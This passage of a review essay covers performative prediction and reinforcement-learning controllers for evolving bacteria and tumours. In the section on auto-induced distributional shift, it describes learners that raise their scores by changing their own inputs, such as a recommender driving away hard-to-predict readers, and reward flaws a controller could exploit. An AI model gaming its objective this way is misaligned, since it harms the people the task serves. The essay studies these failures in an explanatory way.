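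In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount, and that long tails in the distribution of this discrepancy favour the strong form. Their result does not concern evolution, but the distinction also applies to the fishery, where fishing effort above the threshold is harmful because it lowers the total catch.

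### Stable and optimal models

Machine-learning researchers have a more exact theory of targets that react. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proposed a framework for such cases. Let θ be the settings of a model and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Let ℓ(z; φ) be the loss, or error score, of a model φ on a data point z. Then

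L(θ, φ) = average of ℓ(z; φ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

is the loss of model φ on data that θ brought about. Two definitions follow:

θ is performatively stable if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, φ) for every φ

θ is performatively optimal if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(φ, φ) for every φ

A stable model is the best one for the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data its own use would produce. The stable model corresponds to the Nash planner of the fishery and the optimal one to the Stackelberg planner. Perdomo and colleagues themselves connect the optimal model to Stackelberg, for people who adjust their loan applications to a bank's published rule.

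Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With illustrative values, let the forecast chance of heads be 0.5 + θ and the true chance be 0.7 + 0.2θ. A forecaster who starts at 50% sees heads 70% of the time, raises the forecast to 70%, sees 74%, raises it again, and eventually settles at 75%. This stable forecast is exactly right, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast, the one with the lowest average squared error, is 83.3%. It makes heads come up only 76.7% of the time, so it is wrong by almost seven percentage points. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.1833, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

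Retraining converges in this example because each round shrinks the remaining distance to a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable model whenever

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss as the model varies, and β is the most that the slope of the loss changes per unit of change in the model or the data. Informally, the population must respond weakly enough, and the loss must curve sharply enough, for each correction to be smaller than the one before. The condition cannot be loosened. For instance, if the loss lacks that curvature, retraining can swing between two extremes forever, however weak the response.

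Under similar assumptions, a stable model lies within a distance proportional to ε of an optimal one, so the difference is small when the response is weak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the difference can be large without these assumptions. In some cases, stable models even have the highest possible loss. The fishery lies between these extremes, because its reactive manager ends at a stable effort that earns about a third less than the optimal one.

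### Populations with memory

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. Evolution breaks this assumption. In the worked example, the same dose killed 95% of a fresh population but only 23% of one that had already received five treatments.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the population's present state as well:

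new distribution = Tr(old distribution; θ)

where Tr is a fixed rule of change. Stability then requires a pair: a distribution that no longer changes under θ, and a θ that is best for that distribution. Retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now also limits how far differences between past populations can carry over. This is stricter than before. In one of their examples, the population is a single number d that changes to 1 + εd + εθ, and the best model simply predicts d. At ε = 0.6, each correction is 20% larger than the last and retraining never settles. Without the memory term εd, each would be 40% smaller.

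Their convergence theorem does not cover the worked example of resistance. If one population is 0.01% resistant and another 0.02%, a treatment that kills 95% of susceptible organisms raises these shares to about 0.2% and 0.4%. The difference between the shares grows almost twentyfold, but the theorem applies only if it shrinks.

Brown and colleagues want differences to shrink so that each fixed model eventually leads to a single distribution, whatever the population's past. Some evolving populations do not behave this way. In Thomsen and Dubbeldam's simulations, two almost identical tumours ended in very different states under the same control rule. A population that does settle may end in a state that is useless to the controller. Under constant treatment, the population in the worked example becomes wholly resistant, and a score based only on this final state leaves out the treatments that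 worked. One of Brown and colleagues' algorithms keeps the model fixed until the population has nearly settled, then retrains it. Applied to a herbicide, this algorithm would continue spraying until resistance was complete.

The pattern of change also differs. In one common version of the theory, the population moves a constant fraction of the remaining distance towards its new state each round, so most of the change comes early. Resistance spreads slowly at first. The resistant share rose by less than one percentage point over the first three treatments and by 62 points in the fifth. Early data would therefore mislead a controller that expected most of the change to come early.

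*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) also considers changes that the model does not cause, so the stable and optimal points may move. A biological example would be resistant pollen or seed arriving from a neighbour's field, though the paper does not discuss any biological examples.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops all assumptions about how the population responds, including how its response depends on the past. It calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually arose, apart from an error that vanishes over time. "No-regret" algorithms are standard learning methods that guarantee, for any data, an average loss approaching that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The paper proves that any such algorithm produces a stable sequence.

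This guarantee also holds for evolving populations, but it may be of little use there because it is based on how each alternative would perform on populations that the alternative would not have produced. In the worked example, a controller gives fifteen treatments, all with either a strong dose that kills 95% of susceptible organisms or a gentle one that kills 50%. The population starts with one resistant organism per million. The table shows the average share of the population killed per treatment.

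| Dose scored | On populations the strong dose produced | On populations the gentle dose produced |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 32% | 95% |
| Gentle | 17% | 50% |

A farmer who used the strong dose throughout killed 32% on average. On the same populations, the gentle dose would have killed only 17%. The strong dose is therefore stable in the sense used by *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), which describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". If the farmer had used the gentle dose from the start, the average would have been 50%. The gentle dose is therefore better, but it is not stable, because a farmer who used it would calculate every time that the strong dose would kill nearly twice as many.

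The average kill is a crude score because it ignores the damage that survivors do. The ranking of the doses also depends on how many treatments are counted. Over five treatments, the strong dose kills 92% on average and the gentle dose still kills 50%, so the strong dose is then both stable and optimal.

Perdomo, Brown, Farina and their colleagues take their examples from lending, schools and music recommendation, so applying their theorems to weeds or bacteria is an analogy. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) comes closer because it uses the mathematics of natural selection. Its populations are made up of groups of users, and a group grows if a system predicts its members more accurately than members of other groups. If the system never retrains, the group with the highest accuracy eventually takes over. Average accuracy then rises because the remaining users are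 easier to predict, although the model has not improved. With retraining and unlimited data and computing power, one group still tends to take over, but limited data or computing power can allow several to coexist.

In pest control, this selection lowers the controller's performance, because the weeds that a herbicide controls poorly are the ones that multiply. It has the opposite effect on a recommender, whose performance rises as the users it serves badly leave.

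*Social learning of prescribing behavior can promote population optimum of antibiotic use* (2018) models a society that adjusts its antibiotic use as resistance evolves, while resistance responds to that use. Under some conditions in the model, a high enough treatment rate eradicates the disease before resistance can evolve. Under others, resistance spreads and the disease persists even if every patient who sees a doctor receives the drug.

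### Reinforcement learning in an environment that responds

A controller makes a series of decisions, so reinforcement learning fits its task better than one-off prediction. In performative reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy, which is the controller's rule for choosing actions. A policy is stable if it is the best policy in the environment that its own use creates. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier work for seeking only stable policies, which it did by repeatedly optimizing as if the current environment were fixed. The paper looks for optimal policies instead. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that methods of this kind need extra mathematical conditions.

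Mandal also shows that stability is harder to reach here than in prediction. The paper defines two kinds of stability, both of which compare the deployed policy with alternatives. Global stability weights each state by how often the alternative would reach it, and local stability by how often the deployed policy does. Mandal's algorithm randomizes over several policies and approaches local stability however the environment responds. No such guarantee is possible for global stability. In Mandal's counterexample, where rewards come only at the end of a chain of states, local stability is attainable but every mixture of policies falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

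The local test would be weak for a controller that sprays every season. Such a controller almost never meets a population that has recovered during a long break, so the possible benefits of a break hardly count in the test. Far-sightedness makes the problem harder. Mandal proves that when transitions can vary with the policy by up to εP, an algorithm that learns only from its own runs cannot guarantee a global gap smaller than roughly γεP/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor. This limit is εP at γ = 0.5 and 19 times εP at γ = 0.95.

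Adding the resistant share to the controller's state, as in the earlier example of the two fields, would remove part of the problem and allow ordinary reinforcement learning. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that any performative prediction problem can be recast as reinforcement learning, but think the broader framework loses much of the structure that makes these problems tractable.

### Learners that profit from changing their own inputs

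The exaggerated coin forecast scored well by making the coin easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system would find such a strategy. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by modelling its readers better or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

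Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the score. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough training and capacity, and "hidden" otherwise. An incentive can therefore be present for years without effect, until a change in the training method reveals it.

In one test, a learner's reward depends on both its current action and its previous one. Defecting always adds half a point now but subtracts a full point at the next step, so constant defection averages −0.5 per step and constant cooperation averages 0. The designers set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should ignore future rewards and defect. Ordinary training almost always produced defection, but population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth,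 often produced cooperation. Population-based training is a form of selection that acts on the controllers rather than on what they control.

A longer view only partly explains the cooperation, which appeared even when selection was based on a single time step. A learner that cooperates now usually cooperated in the previous step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good scores. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, had the same problem without any selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

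In a simulated news service, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in the readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive by context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

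They study no organisms, and their test treats investment in the future as a failure, though in pest control it would often be a success. The defecting learner resembles the farmer who uses the strong dose, who does better each time but leaves a worse population for the next decision. A zero discount factor would discourage a controller from manipulating its inputs, but it would also stop it from sparing susceptible organisms to slow resistance. A controller that values future rewards can also cause harm if its objective is poor. If it were rewarded for each pest it traps, it could gain by letting pests breed, much like the cobra hunters.

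Context swapping would have the same drawback on farms. A controller that moved to a different farm every season would gain nothing from leaving susceptible pests alive, just as a fishing fleet gains little from catching less when its rivals fish the same stock.

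## Simulated tests of reinforcement learning on evolving cells

Training a controller by reinforcement learning takes far more trial treatments than any hospital could safely provide, so researchers develop such controllers on simulated bacteria and tumours. *Dynamic Control of Stochastic Evolution* (Engelhardt, 2019) describes one controller, CelluDose, that took about 50,000 simulated courses of antibiotic treatment to train. The controller finds its own treatment schedule, but a person has already decided how the cells can evolve, what the controller can observe and what counts as success.

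### Preset cell types and measured variants

CelluDose treats a simulated infection that begins with only susceptible bacteria. Each new cell has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one of three more resistant types. Every four hours the controller receives an exact count of each type and sets the next dose. Its reward is highest if it eliminates all the bacteria within seven days while using little drug. In a version with two drugs, the penalty for using the last-line drug, which doctors hold in reserve, is three times the penalty for using the first-line drug.

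In 1,000 test runs, all with mutations, CelluDose eliminated the bacteria every time, whether it used one drug or two. It gave a low dose until resistant cells appeared, raised the dose while they lasted, and then lowered it again. The one-drug controller still succeeded in every run when Engelhardt raised the mutation rate to 100,000 times its training value. The two-drug controller tolerated a 1,000-fold increase but succeeded in only 47% of runs after a 10,000-fold increase.

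These success rates are less impressive than they look, because a high enough dose killed every type of cell in the model. No run failed during a stretch early in training either, when the one-drug controller gave uniformly high doses. It then learned to use less drug. Engelhardt did not compare CelluDose with simpler schedules, such as raising the dose whenever resistant cells appear, so we don't know how much of the reduction in drug use required learning.

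A flaw in the reward also meant that training could settle on giving no drug at all. Once untreated bacteria had filled the available space, they stopped multiplying, so withholding the drug brought little further penalty and avoided the penalty for using it. Engelhardt fixed this by greatly reducing the penalty for drug use whenever the population had grown beyond its starting size.

*Reinforcement Learning informs optimal treatment strategies to limit antibiotic resistance* (Weaver, Maltas and Scott, 2023) simulates a population of *E. coli* that evolves in response to a controller's choice of antibiotics. The simulation uses laboratory data from *Rational Design of Antibiotic Treatment Plans* (Mira, Crona and colleagues, 2015), which reports how fast bacteria with each of 16 variants of a resistance gene grow under each of 15 antibiotics. At each of 20 steps, the controller picks one of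 the 15 drugs, trying to keep growth low. The population then tends to move to a neighbouring variant that grows faster under that drug.

Weaver and colleagues trained 100 controllers that saw which variant the population carried, and 100 that saw only how well the population was growing and which drug they had used last. They compared both groups with random choice, every possible two-drug cycle, and the optimal policy, calculated from full knowledge of the model. All 100 controllers that saw the variant beat random choice and the two-drug cycles, and some came close to the optimum. Of those that saw only growth and the last drug, 98 beat random choice, and the average one beat every two-drug cycle.

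The successful controllers sometimes chose a drug that was less effective at that moment. For one variant, the drug that suppresses growth most also returns the population to the original variant, from which most drugs drive it back to the troublesome one. The better choice is to tolerate faster growth for one step and steer the population towards variants that later drugs can suppress, much as Sandholm proposed with the idea of traps.

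Random errors in the growth readings made the controllers less effective, but even with errors about as large as the growth values, they held the population's average fitness to 1.41, compared with 1.88 under random drug choice. Accurate readings may matter little here because a controller that remembers its last drug can learn a good alternation without measuring anything. In one sample run, one of the best controllers switched back and forth between two drugs for the first ten steps. The group later reported effective drug cycles with delayed readings and in simulations with up to 1,024 variants.

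In both simulations, the population can evolve only into cell types or variants that were defined before training began. A controller that sees the cell types or the variant therefore has the information it needs to predict what each action will do, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process even though the population evolves.

### Cells that remember treatment

Cells can also become harder to kill without mutating, by switching to a resistant state that their descendants may keep for a while. Kratz and Adamczyk (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Adaptive Cell Populations*, simulated cells that switch towards resistance while a drug is present and back again while it is absent. They show that the best schedule in this model always uses either full treatment or none, so the controller only has to decide when to change between them.

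If the cells have no memory of earlier treatment, mathematicians already know the best schedule, which is continuous treatment at first and then regular alternation between treatment and pauses. The controller found this schedule from growth rates alone, whereas the mathematical solution uses the share of resistant cells, which is harder to measure.

Kratz and Adamczyk then gave the cells a memory, so that cells that had met the drug before became resistant faster the next time. Nobody has calculated the best schedule for this case. The controller used its last five growth readings and learned to switch between treatment and pauses more often as the cells' responses sped up. It held the population down better than constant treatment, the schedule for cells without memory, or a rule that switched whenever the resistant share crossed a threshold, even though Kratz and Adamczyk had searched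 for the best thresholds. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that a later version also worked with noisy measurements and with memory that changed in strength.

Pausing the drug works especially well in this model because resistant cells grow better with the drug than without it, so a pause directly harms them. Kratz and Adamczyk cite evidence of such "drug addiction" from cell cultures, animals and patients. A pause would not directly harm the many resistant bacteria that grow about as well as susceptible ones when the drug is absent.

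### Learning when to pause an antibiotic

*Reinforcement learning for adaptive control of phenotypically heterogeneous bacterial populations* (Kratz, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed model that follows each bacterium separately. Each cell divides its protein production between growth and defence. The antibiotic causes damage, stress proteins repair it, and the cell dies if the damage passes a threshold. When treatment and food supply are constant, surviving cells make more stress proteins, tolerate the drug better and eventually multiply again, without any genetic change.

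The controller receives the growth rate of the whole population, along with a record of growth rates and its own actions over the previous 30 time steps. It has no measurements of the stress proteins, the damage or the mix of cells. A population that is barely growing may be full of stress proteins or badly damaged, and the recent history of treatment helps to tell these apart.

At each decision, the controller either applies the antibiotic or withholds it for a fixed interval. The cost of an interval is the population's growth rate:

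cost = ln(P_after / P_before) / τ

where P is the number of bacteria and τ is the length of the interval. A shrinking population gives a negative cost, and extinction earns a very large bonus. The controller learns to minimize the discounted sum of these costs.

Kratz and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. At γ = 0, the controller would have no reason to accept a pause that pays off later. At γ = 1, the successive terms cancel:

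ln(P₁/P₀) + ln(P₂/P₁) + … + ln(P_T/P_(T−1)) = ln(P_T/P₀)

Without discounting, only the first and last population sizes count. A population that goes from 1,000 bacteria to 100 and then to 10 scores the same as one that goes from 1,000 to a million and then to 10. Kratz and colleagues point out that the controller could therefore let the bacteria become extremely numerous before eliminating them, which could be disastrous for a patient. At γ = 0.99, a change in population 100 intervals ahead gets 37% of the weight of a change now, so a distant decline no longer fully cancels current growth. This discourages large temporary outbreaks but does not rule them out, since the objective sets no upper limit on the population. Kratz and Adamczyk had used a blunter method, ending a training run whenever the population exceeded its starting size.

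Controllers learned to pause treatment at every food level Kratz and colleagues tried. The bacteria multiply during a pause, but they also make fewer stress proteins and become easier to kill. In one experiment with a fluctuating food supply, the team compared the controller's decisions with the bacteria's stress protein levels. Before training, the two were almost unrelated. After training, the controller usually started treatment when the levels were low and stopped when they were high, although it could observe neither the proteins nor the food.

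Kratz and colleagues also tested fixed schedules with a range of pulse lengths. The best fixed schedule depended on the food supply. The learned controller matched or beat it in every environment, because the controller could adjust its rhythm when a population recovered more quickly or slowly than usual. Even where the controller only matched the best fixed schedule, it had the practical advantage that people didn't have to find the right rhythm for each environment by hand.

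The advantage was larger when the controller could also change the food supply. Applying the antibiotic with plentiful food never eliminated the bacteria, and applying it with scarce food only sometimes did. The learned controller eliminated them in all 100 simulations. If the bacteria started out hungry, it first fed them without the antibiotic, which made them grow and become more vulnerable, and then applied the antibiotic while cutting off the food. If some survived, it repeated the sequence. Doctors usually can't control what bacteria in a patient feed on, but the controller also eliminated nearly all populations when the food supply fluctuated and it had no information about the changes.

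The controllers generalized well to new food conditions. Those trained in a single environment did about as well in unfamiliar environments as a controller trained in many, and sometimes better. Kratz and colleagues infer that the controllers had learned to recognize vulnerable bacteria whatever the food supply.

### Mutation and the limits of Q-learning

All these successes involved bacteria with fixed genes. Kratz and colleagues then added mutation to the model, giving each daughter cell a probability μ (mu) of an altered upper limit on its stress proteins, which its descendants inherit. The advantage of the trained controllers over constant treatment shrank as μ rose, and disappeared above about 0.4. At much lower and more realistic mutation rates, the controllers kept a clear advantage throughout the three simulated days. Kratz and colleagues expect this advantage to last for days to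 weeks but to erode as mutations accumulate.

A controller trained on mutating populations (μ = 0.3) did no better than one trained without mutation. Kratz and colleagues attribute this to an assumption of Q-learning, the method they used.

Q-learning estimates a quantity Q(x, a), which is the total discounted cost of taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible from then on. A controller with accurate estimates only has to pick the action with the lowest Q. The estimates must satisfy the Bellman equation:

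Q(x, a) = average of [cost of this interval + γ × lowest Q(x′, a′)]

where x′ is the next state and the lowest value is taken over the possible next actions a′. Training approaches a solution in four steps:

1. The controller takes action a in state x, and records the cost and the next state x′.
2. It adds that cost to γ times its current estimate of the best value available from x′.
3. It moves its estimate of Q(x, a) part of the way towards this sum.
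4. It keeps the record and reuses it later, mixed at random with records from other times.

After many repetitions, Q(x, a) approaches an average over everything that has followed action a in state x. This average is reliable only if the probability of each outcome, given the state and action, stays the same. Mutation breaks this condition because the controller's state is only a record of growth rates and actions, and the same record can come from ordinary bacteria early in treatment or from bacteria that have since evolved stronger defences.

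In this example with invented numbers, the controller sees one such record equally often in both kinds of population. The table gives the total future penalty for each action, and lower is better.

| Population | Treat now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bacteria | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| Evolved bacteria | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Average that the controller learns | −0.3 | +0.2 |

The controller learns to treat in both cases, which is right for ordinary bacteria but wrong for evolved ones. More training makes the averages more precise, but they still don't match either population. The errors also spread, because step 2 uses each state's estimate to calculate the estimates for the states before it.

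Kratz and colleagues describe the mutating population as non-stationary, which is true given what the controller observes, but the simulation's rule for mutation never changes. The problem would disappear if the controller could observe the altered limit in every cell, as it did in the two-field example when the resistant share was added to the state. A record of 30 time steps is apparently long enough to infer how many stress proteins the cells have now, but not how far the population has evolved. Two of the remedies that Kratz and colleagues suggest fit this reading: inferring the population's evolutionary state from context, and training a controller to adapt quickly to changed conditions. The same reading may also explain why CelluDose tolerated so much mutation, since mutations there only added cells of types that the controller was already counting.

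The training may also have failed because there was little left to learn. At μ = 0.3, almost a third of daughter cells mutate, and turning a drug on and off may not be enough to control a population that changes so fast, whatever the schedule. Kratz and colleagues compared their controllers with constant treatment but did not calculate the best result that any controller could achieve against mutating bacteria. Their experiment therefore clearly shows that mutation weakens these controllers, but it is less clear how much of the loss a better learning method could recover.

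### Tumour controllers that missed a cure

Researchers can tell a poor controller from an impossible task if they already know a good policy. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, 2026) constructs such a policy for a simulated tumour. The model tracks sensitive cells, resistant cells that the drug does not affect, and toxicity. The policy waits until competition from sensitive cells has made resistant cells rare, then treats at full strength, and finally gives a low maintenance dose. Mathematical theory suggests this general form, but Dimitrov and Spigler tuned the details themselves and do not claim that the policy is optimal.

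They counted a tumour as cured if it stayed below 5% of its carrying capacity for 200 days in a row, with resistant cells in the minority. They describe the standard criterion as five days, which a controller can meet by causing a temporary crash in the number of sensitive cells.

The learning controllers used actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The actor chooses the dose, the critic estimates the long-run value of each dose, and training shifts the actor towards doses with high estimated value. Dimitrov and Spigler also trained a network by behavioural cloning, in which it learned to reproduce the reference policy's doses from 500 recorded treatments, without any reward.

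| Policy | Cures in 30 test runs |
|---|---|
| Maximum dose throughout | 0 |
| Regular alternation of treatment and pauses | 0 |
| Actor-critic learning from scratch | 0 |
| Reference policy | 30 |
| Imitation of the reference policy | 30 |
| Imitation followed by actor-critic learning | 0 |

The last row is the most surprising, because that controller began with a policy that cured every tumour and unlearned it within 1,000 training updates. It still lost the cure every time when Dimitrov and Spigler varied how much the method favours random exploration, tried another actor-critic method, and penalized the controller for departing from the policy it had imitated.

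The controller gave a low dose from the start, which held the sensitive cells at about 30% of carrying capacity and kept resistant cells rare for all 700 simulated days. This resembles adaptive therapy, in which doctors leave sensitive cells alive to compete with resistant ones. Dimitrov and Spigler note that the policy would have looked good compared with a simple baseline such as the maximum dose. It counts as a failure only because they knew a cure was possible. For a tumour that no treatment could cure, the same outcome might be good.

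The critic wrongly valued the failed policy's dose above the reference dose in 96% of states along the path to a cure, and the error was largest during the maintenance phase. Heavy discounting is an unlikely cause, because with the study's discount factor of 0.999, a cure bonus keeps 73% of its value after 316 steps, the average length of the recorded treatments. Hidden evolution cannot explain the failure either, because the controller received the numbers of both cell types and the model's rules never changed. Dimitrov and Spigler consider their evidence consistent with the critic's errors causing the collapse, but not proof of it. They tested only one model with one set of parameters, and trained three controllers for most settings.

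Imitation was fragile too. With small random errors in its readings, the imitating network cured 5% of tumours, and with larger errors it cured none. The reference policy still cured every tumour when errors were twice the smallest size, and 90% when they were four times that size. The network had copied the reference policy's doses in the recorded situations but evidently had not learned the rules behind them, so it dosed poorly when readings were unfamiliar. Imitation also requires a good policy to copy, and none is available when nobody knows how a population will evolve.

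Learning did better in *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning* (Kidane, Motayed and Wang, 2026). The simulated tumour contains 21 cell types, from fully sensitive to most resistant, and the controller is given the exact number of each. A schedule calculated from the model's equations shrank the tumour by 87.7%. A Q-learning controller with seven possible doses shrank it by 86.9%, and an actor-critic controller that could choose any dose up to the maximum shrank it by 89.1%. Kidane and colleagues do not conclude that the actor-critic controller beat the true optimum. The calculated schedule minimizes a combination of final tumour size, tumour size over the whole ten years, and drug use, so a smaller final tumour does not by itself make a policy better.

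Both controllers were then tested on 100 virtual patients whose cells differed by up to 10% in growth and drug sensitivity. The actor-critic controller shrank tumours by 84.1% on average, compared with 82.8% for the other controller, but its total dose varied more from patient to patient.

This tumour is much easier to treat than Dimitrov and Spigler's. In the model, the most resistant cells divide only a quarter as fast as the most sensitive ones, and the drug kills them nearly two-thirds as fast. Cells never mutate from one type to another, so treatment can only change the proportions of the types present at the start. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other about what actor-critic methods can do, because their tasks were different. Dimitrov and Spigler's task was to find a cure that required a long wait before any treatment, while the task here was to steadily suppress cells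 that the drug could always kill.

### Prescribing for many patients

Antibiotic resistance also builds up across a community, so treating one patient may make the drug less effective for later ones. *abx_amr_simulator* (2026), a software package by Lee and Blumberg, lets researchers study this trade-off. Users set how quickly resistance to each drug rises with prescribing and falls without it, and how noisy, biased or delayed the controller's information is.

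*Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* (2026) uses the package to compare learned controllers with a fixed rule that gives each patient the antibiotic with the highest expected benefit for that patient, or none if no drug is likely to help. The reward counts only patients' outcomes, with no penalty for resistance. A controller therefore has a reason to withhold antibiotics only if it learns that prescribing now will make treatment less effective for later patients.

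With perfect information, the fixed rule led to about a third of new infections being resistant. Controllers that chose each treatment directly gave inconsistent results, especially with two antibiotics. Those that chose among 9 or 15 prescribing strategies written by the researchers did better than the fixed rule and kept resistance lower.

In another experiment, resistance figures arrived only once every 90 steps and contained errors. Controllers that chose treatments directly learned to prescribe mostly just after each update and to cut back as the figures became outdated. Among these controllers, those without a memory of earlier observations did better than those with it in two of the three scenarios and about as well in the third. The hardest test combined delayed and noisy figures with uncertain information about more patients. In that test, the fixed rule drove resistance to its maximum,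 while controllers that chose among strategies kept it low.

When the controllers could distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients, they mainly treated the high-risk group. They did slightly better when the information exaggerated the difference between the groups than when it was accurate, possibly because exaggeration made them withhold more treatment from low-risk patients. But an average of 56% of low-risk patients in that experiment had an infection, so the controllers were protecting future patients partly by leaving infected people untreated. A health service would have to judge that trade-off on ethical grounds as well as by the total reward.

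The fixed rule is also a weak baseline because, by design, it does not account for future effects. The study does not compare the learned controllers with a fixed rule that does, such as always reserving antibiotics for high-risk patients. Some of the learned controllers' advantage may therefore come from the strategies the researchers designed rather than from learning when to use each one.

### The assumptions that simulators build in

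In most of these models, the programmers' rules for how the population could change also ensured that pausing or switching treatment would help.

| Study | How the population can change | What makes restraint or switching useful |
|---|---|---|
| Engelhardt | Mutation to three preset resistant types | Lower doses reduce toxicity, and higher ones still kill every type |
| Weaver and colleagues | Mutation among 16 measured variants | Different drugs suppress different variants |
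| Kratz and Adamczyk | Reversible switching between two states | Resistant cells revert, and grow worse without the drug |
| Kratz and colleagues | Changing protein levels, and mutation of one trait in a separate test | Stress proteins decline without the drug |
| Dimitrov and Spigler | Mutation to one resistant type | Sensitive cells suppress resistant ones |
| Kidane and colleagues | Changing proportions of 21 preset types | Resistant cells grow more slowly |
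| *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* | A single resistance level for each drug | Resistance falls when prescribing stops |

When a controller learns to pause treatment in such a model, that strategy follows from the programmers' assumptions. It is useful wherever those assumptions hold, and the models let researchers compare policies under identical conditions. But if real resistance persists after treatment stops, the controller would still pause as though resistance faded.

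Measured data reduce this problem but don't remove it. Weaver and colleagues' simulation uses growth rates measured in real bacteria, but it allows mutations at only four positions in one gene. Weaver and colleagues point out that the *E. coli* genome has about five million positions, and that growth rates alone may reveal too little about the state of a population that can evolve in so many ways. They also kept drug concentrations constant, whereas concentrations in a patient rise and fall.

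Failures in simulation are in some ways more informative than successes. A simulated population is simpler than a real one, and the controller can train on it thousands of times, so there is little reason to expect a method that fails there to work on patients without changes. Actor-critic learning failed on a simulated tumour described by only three equations, even though the controller could observe the tumour's full state. But a single failure can result from unusual parameters, and Kratz and colleagues' mutation test included rates far above those of real bacteria.

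Few of the studies tested a controller against a kind of change that was not in its training. Engelhardt changed how often mutations occurred but not what they could produce, and Kidane and colleagues varied growth and drug sensitivity by at most 10%. Kratz and colleagues went furthest. They trained controllers on bacteria whose genes did not change, then tested them on bacteria whose defences could evolve. In a harder and more realistic test, a separate team would write new rules of evolution after training had finished, including types of resistance that the controller's designers had not considered.

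## Experiments in the laboratory and in patients

Experiments on living cells can expose mistakes that don't show up in simulation, because simulated cells evolve only by the rules a programmer wrote. Researchers have tried much simpler controllers on bacteria and patients than they have trained in simulation. One laboratory test followed drug sequences fixed in advance, and the best-known cancer trial used a single rule for pausing treatment.

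### Why the order of drugs matters

Doctors often give a patient several antibiotics in succession, usually without guidance on the order. In *Steering Evolution with Sequential Therapy*, Nichol, Jeavons and colleagues (2015) built a mathematical model to find out how much the order could matter. They based it on the growth rates of 16 *E. coli* variants under 15 antibiotics, the same data that Weaver and colleagues later used to train their controllers.

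The 16 growth rates under any one drug form a fitness landscape. A peak in this landscape is a variant that grows faster than every variant one mutation away. In the model, the whole population carries the same variant and moves to a faster-growing neighbour whenever the right mutation arises, and doctors continue each drug until the population reaches a peak. If a landscape has several peaks, the population may get stuck on a low one, where the drug still works fairly well. The landscapes for 14 of the 15 antibiotics had more than one peak.

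Let μ be the list of probabilities that the population starts as each variant. Let X\* be the matrix, or table, that gives the probability of ending on each peak under drug X from each possible start, and Y\* the same for drug Y. The population's final state is then

μ · X\* · Y\* if the doctor gives X first

μ · Y\* · X\* if the doctor gives Y first

The order of multiplication usually matters for matrices, and for every pair of the 15 antibiotics, the order changed the result for at least one starting variant. When Nichol and colleagues generated a million pairs of random landscapes, the order was irrelevant in only 0.132% of them.

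Their example with ampicillin shows how large the effect can be. They assumed that every variant was equally likely at the start.

| Treatment before ampicillin | Chance that ampicillin then selects the most resistant variant |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Ampicillin with sulbactam | 100% |
| Ampicillin with sulbactam, then cefprozil | 0% |

The landscape for ampicillin with sulbactam has a single peak, which is also the highest peak for ampicillin alone, so treatment with the combination prepares the population to resist ampicillin. Cefprozil then moves the population to a different variant, the lowest of ampicillin's three peaks, and the population stays there under ampicillin.

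The model also implies that no drug can reliably undo the effect of another. Populations that started from different variants can converge on the same peak, and no later drug can then return each to its own starting point. A repeating cycle of drugs that returns the bacteria to their original variant is possible only if the doctor knows what that variant was, and hospitals do not routinely measure this.

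About 70% of all possible sequences of two to four drugs promoted resistance to the last drug, so an arbitrary sequence is more likely to do harm than good. Even well-chosen earlier drugs ruled out the most resistant variant for only some of the 15 antibiotics: 3 with one earlier drug, 6 with two, and 7 with three. These results cover only four mutations in one gene, and the model does not predict how long a drug takes to move the population from one variant to another.

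### Collateral effects in evolved bacteria

A controller could also plan a drug sequence without genetic data if it knew how resistance to one drug changes the response to others. Bacteria that evolve resistance to one drug sometimes become more vulnerable to a second, which biologists call collateral sensitivity. They can also become harder to kill with the second drug, which is called cross-resistance.

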